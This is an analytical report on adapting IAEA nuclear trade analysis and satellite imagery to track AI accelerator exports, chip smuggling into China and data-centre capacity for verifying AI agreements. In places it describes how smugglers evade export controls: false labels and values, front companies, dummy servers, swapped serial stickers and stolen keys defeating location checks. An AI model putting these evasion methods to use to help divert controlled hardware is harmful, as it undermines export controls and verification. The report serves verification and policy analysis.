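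|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter A | 12,000 | $540,000 | $45 | No | Ordinary gauges |
| Exporter B | 40 | $41,200 | $1,030 | Yes | Controlled transducers |
| Exporter C | 3 | $27,000 | $9,000 | No | Laboratory instruments |
| Exporter D | 2,020 | $120,000 | $59 | No | 2,000 ordinary gauges and 20 controlled transducers |
| Exporter E | 20 | $20,500 | $1,025 | Yes | 10 cheap gauges and 10 expensive instruments |

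The filter correctly picks out Exporter B. It misses the 20 transducers from Exporter D because the cheap gauges in the same month pull down the average, and it flags Exporter E although none of its goods cost about $1,000. Both errors come from averaging, and separate customs declarations would often remove them. Without those declarations, the method is most reliable for small quantities. But the European Union and some other countries treat a figure as confidential if it would reveal a single shipment, so some of the most useful entries may never be published.

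A buyer in a hurry can also overpay and unintentionally evade the filter. Fitzpatrick notes that procurement agents often paid up to 50% above the market price. At a 50% premium, a $1,000 transducer would cost $1,500 and fall outside the range. A wider range would catch it but also include more irrelevant trade, and the analyst would have to adjust the limits as market prices changed.

Every other item on the control lists needs similar treatment, and the code, price and technical description are in different documents. The Joint Research Centre wrote a program called The Big Table to connect them. If one table links an item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list to an item on the European list, and another links the European item to an HS code, the program can link the first item to the code. Analysts can attach notes, such as the price at which a transducer deserves attention. *Tools for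 trade analysis and open source information monitoring for nonproliferation* (2015) reports that the developers later connected the program to the IAEA's physical model, so that an analyst could start from a process such as centrifuge enrichment and find the customs codes for its equipment.

### From a trade record to an inspection plan

Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows Malin Ardhammar, a senior analyst at the agency. Ardhammar begins by asking whether a country has traded any goods relevant to safeguards. She draws on the country's declarations, trade databases, industry websites and records of the IAEA's technical assistance to the country. Analysts regularly monitor some goods, including reactor parts and several forms of uranium. They look at others, such as lasers, mass spectrometers, carbon fibre and pressure transducers, when a case requires it.

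She then checks whether the sources agree on the quantity and type of goods, the date and place of the transaction, the names and addresses of the supplier and recipient, and the nuclear activities that would explain the trade.

Differences in how countries record shipments can complicate the first check. Suppose a state declares an import of 10 tonnes of uranium, while the exporter's customs records show 11.8 tonnes of uranium concentrate. The figures agree if the concentrate is the oxide U₃O₈, which is about 85% uranium by weight. If the exporter had recorded 15 tonnes, the shipment would have contained 12.7 tonnes of uranium, and the analyst would look for an explanation for the other 2.7 tonnes. Part of it might be in transit, or the two countries might have recorded the shipment in different years.

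Trade data can also change the inspection plan for a state that has done nothing wrong. Trade analysis directly affects the agency's estimate of how long the state would need to complete an acquisition path (Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues, 2021, *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance*). Under the revised procedure that the IAEA described in 2025, a path is near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if it would take two to five years, and long term if it would take more than five. Outside experts helped the agency define a model hidden plant, with standard times for processing a significant quantity and a list of the industry, equipment and knowledge needed to build and run it. Trade analysts help establish which items on that list the state already has.

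Suppose analysts estimate that a state would need six years to enrich enough uranium in a hidden plant, partly because its industry cannot make centrifuge rotors. Over the next three years, the state's factories import carbon fibre and filament winding machines, and start exporting high-pressure gas tanks. This trade is lawful and probably innocent, but the factories now have much of the skill needed to make a carbon-fibre rotor. If the analysts reduce their estimate to four years, the route moves from long term to medium term. The agency may then raise its target for detecting the route and check more often for signs of work on centrifuges.

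Exports help to show what a country can make for itself. Versino, Marinova and colleagues (2018), in *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities*, tested a standard economic measure called revealed comparative advantage:

revealed comparative advantage = product's share of the country's exports ÷ product's share of world exports

If precision machine tools make up 3% of a country's exports and 1% of the world's, the ratio is 3, which suggests a strong domestic industry. A low ratio is harder to interpret, because a country may make excellent machine tools and use nearly all of them at home. IAEA analysts also search business directories for manufacturers and try to find out what each one makes.

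### How buyers stay out of the records

Goods often pass through a country with little connection to the maker or the user. Fitzpatrick describes how Alfred Hempel, a German dealer, diverted about 15 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water in 1983. It was intended for West Germany but went through Switzerland and Dubai to India. An analyst with only Norway's export record could have looked for it in the wrong country. Hempel also often sent heavy water in consignments of just under 1,000 kg, the amount at which suppliers had to give notice of some transfers.

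Free-trade zones make such detours easier. Tarvainen warns that trade controls there may be minimal and that the host state may not know what passes through. Dubai eventually became the hub of Khan's network.

The paperwork can also be false. Two members of the network in South Africa altered an innocent company's old order forms to buy flow meters and other special equipment in Germany for Pakistan's centrifuge plants. They then sent the equipment from South Africa to Dubai. The German supplier had a plausible order from a real company, and the first customs entry would have looked normal. Other buyers hid a critical component in a long list of useless goods, or imported unfinished parts that the export controls did not cover.

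Analysts may still be able to connect false shipments through the traders' names. *Trick of the Trade* (2020), by the American research organisation C4ADS, used millions of trade records to examine purchases for Pakistan's nuclear programme. Governments' export control lists already named more than 100 entities, and the researchers identified another 46 with a high risk of buying illicitly for the programme, judging by what they traded and with whom. For India, C4ADS used public tenders to find 222 companies with contracts at nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards, 86 of which had worked for more than one facility. *Signals in the Noise*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its two-year pilot with C4ADS to apply machine learning to similar public data. But outsiders already knew of the Indian and Pakistani programmes, so researchers could work outwards from known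 buyers or facilities, which they could not do for a programme that nobody suspected.

A country can also buy the machines that make parts. In the early 1980s Pakistan tried to buy metal components for nuclear weapons along with the precision lathes needed to make more. Iraq bought machine tools and their laser alignment systems separately because it could not legally buy the combination from the United States. In 1987 it secretly acquired half of H+H Metalform, a German maker of flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin tubes. Customs records may show that a machine arrived but not the thousands of parts it later makes, so trade analysts have to look for the machine and its raw material.

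Designs and advice may leave no customs entry. Khan's network put centrifuge designs on computer disks, which made them easy to copy. The Additional Protocol would not close this gap even if every state observed it. *Supporting the additional protocol* (2021) points out that the protocol requires states to declare their own fuel-cycle research but not transfers of technology to other countries. National export controls cover many such transfers, but those records stay with the national authorities.

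### Committee 25 and what followed

The agency had its best chance of getting regular information about refusals in the years after Libya's disclosure. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they deny an export licence, so that a buyer refused by one government cannot simply go to another. In 2009 Tarvainen wrote that the IAEA was not regularly told of these denials.

Agency staff had tried to change this through Committee 25, which the Board of Governors set up in 2005 to consider ways of strengthening safeguards. They proposed that the Board ask all member states to voluntarily provide information on exports of specified equipment, procurement enquiries, export denials and relevant reports from commercial suppliers. The committee could not agree on any specific recommendations.

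Fitzpatrick argued in September 2007 that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group should share both approvals and denials with the IAEA, and that the Director General could ask states for export and import data on his own authority. In practice, the agency still asked governments individually, and they sent what they chose. Several were supplying information when Tarvainen wrote, and Marinova again referred to several states in 2014. A buyer could therefore reduce the risk of discovery by approaching companies in countries that did not supply information.

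The work continued under a different arrangement. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a list of projects for which it wanted outside support, placed trade analysis in the section that also collects news and scientific papers. The European Commission, Britain and Hungary had projects to improve the data or the methods, and Germany helped to train analysts. One aim was to deploy The Big Table on the safeguards department's network, although Versino and colleagues had reported about a decade earlier that the trade unit was already using the program. Another was to monitor world trade in phosphate minerals, from which a state can extract uranium. According to UKNNL's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, Britain's project studied whether predictive methods could help analysts recognise undeclared activity, and how the agency might obtain more information.

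The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still lists awareness of nuclear trade among the abilities for which the agency needs outside help. Trade awareness is not among the 17 highest priorities, which range from safeguards for new types of reactor to analysis of environmental samples. The regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, but improvements depend heavily on contributions from member states and other partners, so better trade analysis will have to compete for their support.

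## What trade records can show about AI chips

Customs statistics have revealed very little about the smuggling of AI accelerators into China, even though accelerators seem well suited to the methods the IAEA uses on pressure gauges. The chips are expensive, few companies make them, and nearly every country has to import them. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of them into China despite American export controls, and outsiders know about that trade mostly from court papers, journalists and sellers' files.

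### Who holds the records

Nvidia designs most of the accelerators that AI developers use but does not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the designs onto silicon wafers, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC joins the processor and memory in one package. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Foxconn then build these packages into computers, often with eight in each, and sell them to cloud companies, data-centre operators and distributors.

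The records are most complete at the start of the supply chain. TSMC knows how many processors it has packaged, and the memory makers know how many stacks they have sold. Each Nvidia Blackwell B200 carries eight stacks, so a cluster of 78,000 needs 624,000. Nvidia has serial numbers and the names of its direct customers, but knows much less about what happens to the chips after it sells them. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

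*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres, partly because few firms work at the early stages of the chip supply chain. It adds that hidden sites may be hard to find, and that developers are learning to spread one training run over many buildings. But a manufacturer can keep accurate records and still not know who its customer is working for. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security paper, notes that TSMC was under investigation over its part in making chips for Huawei, a Chinese company on an American export blacklist.

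### The customs codes

The same AI accelerator falls under different HS codes as it moves along the supply chain, and each code also covers many other products.

| HS code | Official scope | AI hardware | What else shares the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Accelerators not yet on a board | Processors for phones, cars and laptops |
| 8542.32 | Memories | High-bandwidth memory | Memory for phones and laptops |
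| 8473.30 | Parts of computers | Boards that carry accelerators | Motherboards, fans, cases |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some accelerator cards | Graphics cards for games |

A chip can enter trade statistics more than once. If a Taiwanese factory sends a board to Mexico, and a factory there builds it into a server for a customer in Texas, the board appears under HS code 8473.30 and then again, inside the server, under 8471.50. Adding the two figures would count the chip twice. The US export control list has a category for advanced chips, but that category does not appear in other countries' trade statistics. Any state can add digits to an HS code for its own use, so an AI agreement could require a separate national code for accelerators above a certain speed. That would make lawful trade much easier to follow,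 though a smuggler would still use a false code.

### A price filter for servers

Price separates an AI server from an ordinary one more clearly than it separates a controlled pressure transducer from a cheap gauge. When Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in 2024, Huang said they would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press figures showing that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. The average was about $33,800 a chip, which is consistent with Huang's range. At that price, the chips in an eight-chip server come to about $270,600, while an ordinary server costs perhaps $8,000.

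A filter on code 8471.50 might therefore keep only monthly records with a unit value between $200,000 and $500,000. Suppose one country exports 1,500 AI servers to another in a month at Megaspeed's average price, and no other servers. The record lists 1,500 items worth $406 million and passes the filter. If the country also exports 20,000 ordinary servers at $8,000 each, the record lists 21,500 items worth $566 million, an average of $26,300. The filter discards this record, although AI servers make up more than 70% of its value.

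The two prices are so far apart that an analyst can still recover something. If the record contains only two kinds of server:

AI servers ≈ (total value − number of servers × ordinary price) ÷ (AI server price − ordinary price)

If the analyst uses the correct price for ordinary servers, $8,000, the estimate is 1,500 AI servers. Wrongly assuming $4,000 raises the estimate to 1,800, and assuming $12,000 lowers it to about 1,190. An error of 20% would not hide a very large purchase, but it could easily hide 200 servers. Complete racks need their own price band, because a rack with 72 Blackwell chips costs around $3 million and the shipper may declare it as a single item.

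This calculation can find AI-class hardware and give a rough quantity. It cannot identify the model, the final owner or the next destination, and it depends on accurate paperwork. Grunewald and Fist cite Chinese sellers who told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys. A smuggler can also declare a value that matches the false label, which would be very low for 130 kg of tea, about the weight of an eight-chip server. The filter is therefore much better at detecting chips when they arrive lawfully in Southeast Asia than when they leave for China.

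Analysts can learn more from an import figure by comparing it with an on-site count. Nvidia's staff catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than the company had imported. Epoch AI estimates that the missing hardware has the computing capacity of about 111,000 H100 chips. At 33% utilisation, it could complete a training run of nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

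The gap does not prove smuggling. Huang told the senators that chips often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. He also said that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks, after which Nvidia's top lawyer put the company on a no-sale list. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. An international agency in Nvidia's position could have asked Singapore and Malaysia to account for the gap.

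### How many chips reached China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. There is no register of the chips that reached China despite the rules, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found.

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Their model multiplied the likely number of sellers by the volume each one handled. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

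Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of AI chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity, and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from alleged diversions outside China, which total 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for allegations that may be wrong and for undetected smuggling. Its median is 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second starts from sellers inside China and has a median of 700,000.

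The export-side calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been detected. If 150,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents really arrived and investigators have found 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. At a detection rate of 25%, the total is 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI allows for this whole range. It chose 25% as the middle value partly because of evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

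A third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its Chinese market partly on their method. All three also take much of their evidence from the same few newspaper investigations. If those reporters met an unusual set of sellers, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

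Customs data were more useful for chips leaving China. Grunewald and Fist cite a *Nikkei Asia* analysis that found that shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022. These sales evaded American sanctions, not Chinese ones, so the sellers presumably had little reason to disguise the goods on Chinese customs forms.

### What gave the smugglers away

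In the American prosecutions, the export documents usually looked normal. The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people, named in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026), with diverting at least $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China. The servers went first to a buyer in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that inspectors had seen non-working dummies and that the real machines were already in China.

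A recording from 18 December 2025 gave investigators better evidence. According to the indictment, Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, and several others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on equipment the day before the US Commerce Department was due to inspect it. Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026, while Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors also say the buyer could not have stored or used everything it ordered, which trade analysts could have noticed without a recording. Epoch AI estimates the servers held about 80,000 chips, which would need well over 100 megawatts of power, and an importer with that much hardware ought to have a very large data centre.

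In a Los Angeles case, a small Californian company called ALX Solutions addressed its shipments to firms in Malaysia and Singapore, where it could export without a licence at the time. Prosecutors allege in their complaint, on the evidence of bank records, that those firms had not paid for the goods and that the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China.

In a third case, prosecutors in Tampa say the buyer of controlled Nvidia chips was Janford Realtor, an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. Anyone who checked the buyer's name against a business register could have asked why an estate agency wanted the chips, much as an IAEA analyst asks why a country without graphite reactors is buying graphite.

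Sellers' staff can take part in smuggling. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over forged export documents (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026)). The indictment alleges that 74 of 130 servers with Blackwell B300 chips entered China.

These cases are a skewed sample, because prosecutors bring charges when they have messages, recordings or bank transfers. A smuggler detected only through a statistical anomaly would probably never be tried. Even so, investigators could seize phones and demand bank records because they had police powers in their own countries, which an international agency would lack.

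### Sellers, resale and location checks

Sellers could know more than customs officers do, but American law gives them little reason to find out. Grunewald and Fist write that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so companies tend to do minimal checking. At the time of their writing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Checks by sellers are not always enough either. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI lists it as a diversion.

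Several proposals would extend the record beyond the first sale. Grunewald and Fist want companies to notify the bureau of every export, re-export and change of owner. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington research institute, would add certified distributors, approved shippers and digital waybills. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide registry with a chain of custody for each chip. Although a smuggler would not report an illegal sale, the registry would still show the last lawful owner, and an inspector could ask that owner to produce the chip.

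Location checks get evidence from the chip itself. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away. A smuggler could not make a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, reply in less than 25 milliseconds. A slow reply may only mean a congested network, and a chip without an internet connection cannot reply, so either case would require a visit. Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could send the reply from a computer in Malaysia.

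| Record | What it gives | How a smuggler gets round it | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs statistics | Rough quantities between countries | A false description and value | Either trading country |
| Sellers' records | Model, serial numbers, first buyer | A front company | A few large firms |
| Resale register | The last lawful owner | An unreported sale | Every later owner |
| Location check | Approximate place of one chip | A stolen key, or no connection | Chip designer and owner |

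Nvidia has developed software that can indicate the country in which a chip is running. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that customers can choose whether to install it, so smugglers can avoid it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that Nvidia described the software as a tool for monitoring the health and inventory of a customer's chips, and did not formally confirm that it could locate them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to the American congressman Bill Foster, Nvidia's representatives said privately that they thought mandatory tracking was technically possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called it potentially infeasible.

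China's objections may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. In 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the complaint. China is unlikely to accept a rival's tracking device in its data centres as treaty verification unless its own engineers can examine the design.

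### American legislation in December 2026

Foster is a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of checking for exported chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products within a year of the law taking effect. The mechanism could be location signals or periodic inspections. Rehman objects that inspections at predictable intervals give owners time to move equipment, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. The stickers and dummy servers in the Super Micro case make this a strong objection.

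The act is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed on 3 December. Congress had not passed the package by 5 December.

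On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States. Licence applications would give officials a record of the buyer and intended use before shipment. The rule's effect depends largely on how officials apply the exception. A CBS investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)).

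A stricter ban may also push trade out of official records. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, and July. An AI agreement that allowed imports but required states to declare them would give honest buyers no reason to mislabel chips, so any remaining false labels would be more suspicious.

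### Chips that trade records miss

A chip that a country makes and uses at home never passes through customs, so foreign customs data do not directly show how many Ascend accelerators China's Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes for Huawei. Analysts can still track SMIC's imports of machines and memory for as long as it needs them. The United States is easier to observe at present because it imports most of its AI servers. That will change if chip production, packaging and assembly all move there, and TSMC's production of Blackwell wafers in Arizona suggests they might.

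Customs archives can help reconstruct how many chips a country bought in 2022, but not how many still work, because owners do not file customs forms when they scrap servers. Without scrapping records, a state could say that missing chips had worn out.

Trade records don't show who rents computing remotely. Malaysia's import figures, for example, would include the servers but not their foreign users. At the December hearing, Senator Scott mentioned reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch AI leaves such use out of its estimates because no chips enter China, and notes that American rules generally permit it.

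Many exports to China are also lawful. Epoch AI counts almost $18 billion of H20s that went there before the 2025 restrictions, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, and the United States still allows sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. Smuggled chips are evidence that someone broke American law, but not that China broke a commitment, since it has no international duty to declare its accelerators. Selling the smuggled chips is legal there.

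### Capacity and conduct

These records measure a state's computing capacity but not how the state uses it. A government that declared all its chips but lied about their use would pass any check based on trade data.

The best reply is that a duty to declare chips makes trade records evidence of what a state has done, as well as what it could do. If a state's imports and domestic production exceed what it has declared, and it cannot explain the difference, it has broken the agreement whether or not anyone proves that a training run took place. For declared chips, Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep registries of what their chips do, and that inspectors verify these until the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Trade records help establish the total that the registries must account for.

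That works only if the total is accurate enough. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 30 clusters of 39,000 H100s. Each of those clusters could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. China's total stock was about 2 million H100-equivalents, so analysts would have to count it to within about 2% to notice one such cluster. Customs statistics with errors of 20% are not accurate enough. For chips made outside China, the production and sales records of TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers might be accurate enough, but only if their governments required them to share the records and someone could check them. For China's own chips, inspectors would need similar access to SMIC and Huawei.

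## Satellite images of nuclear sites and data centres

Centrifuges and AI chips both have to be housed in buildings, which satellites can photograph without the government's cooperation. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, and the IAEA has monitored them mainly through commercial satellite images. Researchers use the same kind of image to estimate how many chips the largest AI data centres hold.

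### What an image adds to a declared map

Most commercial satellites record sunlight reflected from the ground. The detail in an image depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 metres, the resolution of the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, an analyst can see newly cleared land or a large new building. At 50 cm, the analyst can also see vehicles, fences and rows of machinery. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives image prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

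IAEA analysts routinely use satellite images to check what states report, plan inspections and detect changes at a site, according to *Completing the picture* (2016). Suppose a state's declared map of a research reactor site shows fourteen buildings, but an analyst counts fifteen in an image. Sentinel-2 images show grass where the extra building now stands on 26 February and bare soil there on 3 March, so work began between those dates. Sharper images show a roof in June and a tall exhaust stack in September, which could mean that the building will handle radioactive material.

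The building's absence from the site map is not yet a breach, because the Additional Protocol's yearly update covers the previous calendar year. A building begun in March 2026 need not be on the map until May 2027. But if the building is a nuclear facility, the current rule requires the state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build. The analyst can therefore ask the state what the building is for and whether that rule applies. The agency distributes images through an internal program, the Geospatial Exploitation System. *Enhancing the Geospatial Exploitation System within the IAEA Department of Safeguards* sets out plans to load states' digital site maps into the system and connect it to their protocol declarations.

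Some satellites also measure heat. The American Landsat satellites have thermal pixels about 100 metres wide, which can be small enough to show the warm water that a large reactor discharges into a lake. An analyst could use thermal images to check a claim that the reactor was shut down. They would help much less with a centrifuge plant, which uses little power and may look the same whether it is running or idle.

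According to Xinhua, the IAEA's total for 2025 was more than 2,800 satellite images, or nearly eight a day for about 190 states with safeguards agreements. An emergency can sharply increase the number needed for one country. After the accident at the Fukushima power station in March 2011, the IAEA acquired 157 images of Japan by the end of May, 130 of them donated. At that rate, it would acquire about 700 images of one country in a year, about a quarter of its 2025 total.

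### The Iranian sites since June 2025

On 9 June 2025, four days before Israel began its attacks, an Airbus satellite photographed a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan. The containers probably held highly enriched uranium. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, believes much of Iran's stock was in the tunnels when the war started and has stayed there. He called this a "best estimate", because inspectors have not been able to check the containers or their seals.

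The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that analysts noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to as much as 60%. On 6 February the agency told Iran about the traffic and asked to verify the material as soon as possible. Iran replied the same day that normal safeguards were "untenable". The vehicles could have been clearing rubble or removing uranium, and the agency had no way to find out which. Analysts also saw activity at the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but could not confirm its "nature and purpose" without access.

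Images were more useful for assessing damage. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, the agency stopped its remaining inspections. By 3 March, its analysts could see that the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz had been hit. On 29 March they saw severe damage to a heavy water plant that Iran said had been attacked two days earlier.

Satellite images could not show where Iran's enriched uranium went. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. As solid uranium hexafluoride, it would fill only about 130 litres. The IAEA based its estimate on past inspections and operating records, and said it could not provide any information on the stockpile's "current size,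 composition or whereabouts".

The search has failed to pinpoint even a whole enrichment plant. Iran declared a new one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan.

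A government can also make satellite images less useful by covering a site. Iran has built roofs over badly damaged buildings at Natanz and Isfahan, and analysts quoted in UNB's *Satellite images show new activity at Iran nuclear sites amid protest tensions* think the roofs are meant to block the view from above. Iran could then search the ruins for equipment or uranium unseen, although the roofs may also be there to keep out rain.

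Outside groups draw bolder conclusions from the same kind of evidence. In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, said it had found a fortified site under a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. Anadolu Ajansı's *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi inşa* reports that the institute used Sentinel-2 images to date the stages of construction, starting in December 2025. The images are good evidence of digging and its speed, but a nuclear purpose is an inference from the location, and Iran has built many underground sites.

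The Institute for Science and International Security also wants the IAEA to tell its members more. Its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) criticizes the agency for listing bombed sites only as "affected", despite public information about the damage, and for leaving out other places where the uranium might be. The complaint about damage is reasonable, since anyone can check the damage in published images. The agency has more reason to be cautious about the uranium, because a government may act on a location that the agency names.

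### Recognising a data centre

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors. Epoch AI launched a public dataset on large AI data centres in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. The table combines this advice with advice from the Federation of American Scientists.

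| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Main hall | A very large building, often with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses look similar, but have trucks and loading bays around the edges |
| Cooling | Boxes or towers with fans, on the roof or beside the hall | Amazon's standard design has no obvious outside fans |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, close to the hall | Some of the largest AI sites have few |
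| Substation | A grey yard with transformers and cables | In China and hot, dry countries it is often indoors |

The search for a data centre usually starts with a written source, such as a news report. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked at satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres near one of Meta's in Ohio.

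Images taken over several months show when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and installed the cooling. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of data centres in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and in Memphis with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies. Analysts could test a state's declared opening dates in the same way. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out whether a finished site is running, but drone flights would need the host country's permission.

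### From fans to chips

The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat a site can remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts using standard industry conversion factors.

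The next step is to work out how much power reaches the computers, which engineers call IT power:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

The evidence is unusually good for the site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building, based on the cooling, the likely chips, company statements and other sources. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. If a building needs 1.4 watts in total for every watt its computers use, about 105 megawatts go to the computers. Eight such buildings would have 840 megawatts of IT power, close to the 824 that Epoch AI now lists for the site.

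The Nvidia Blackwell chips at Abilene draw about 1,200 watts each. Multiplying by the overhead factor of 1.74 gives nearly 2.1 kilowatts per chip, so 824 megawatts corresponds to about 395,000 chips. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the site is equivalent to roughly 1 million H100s. Epoch AI's own figure is 1,019,000.

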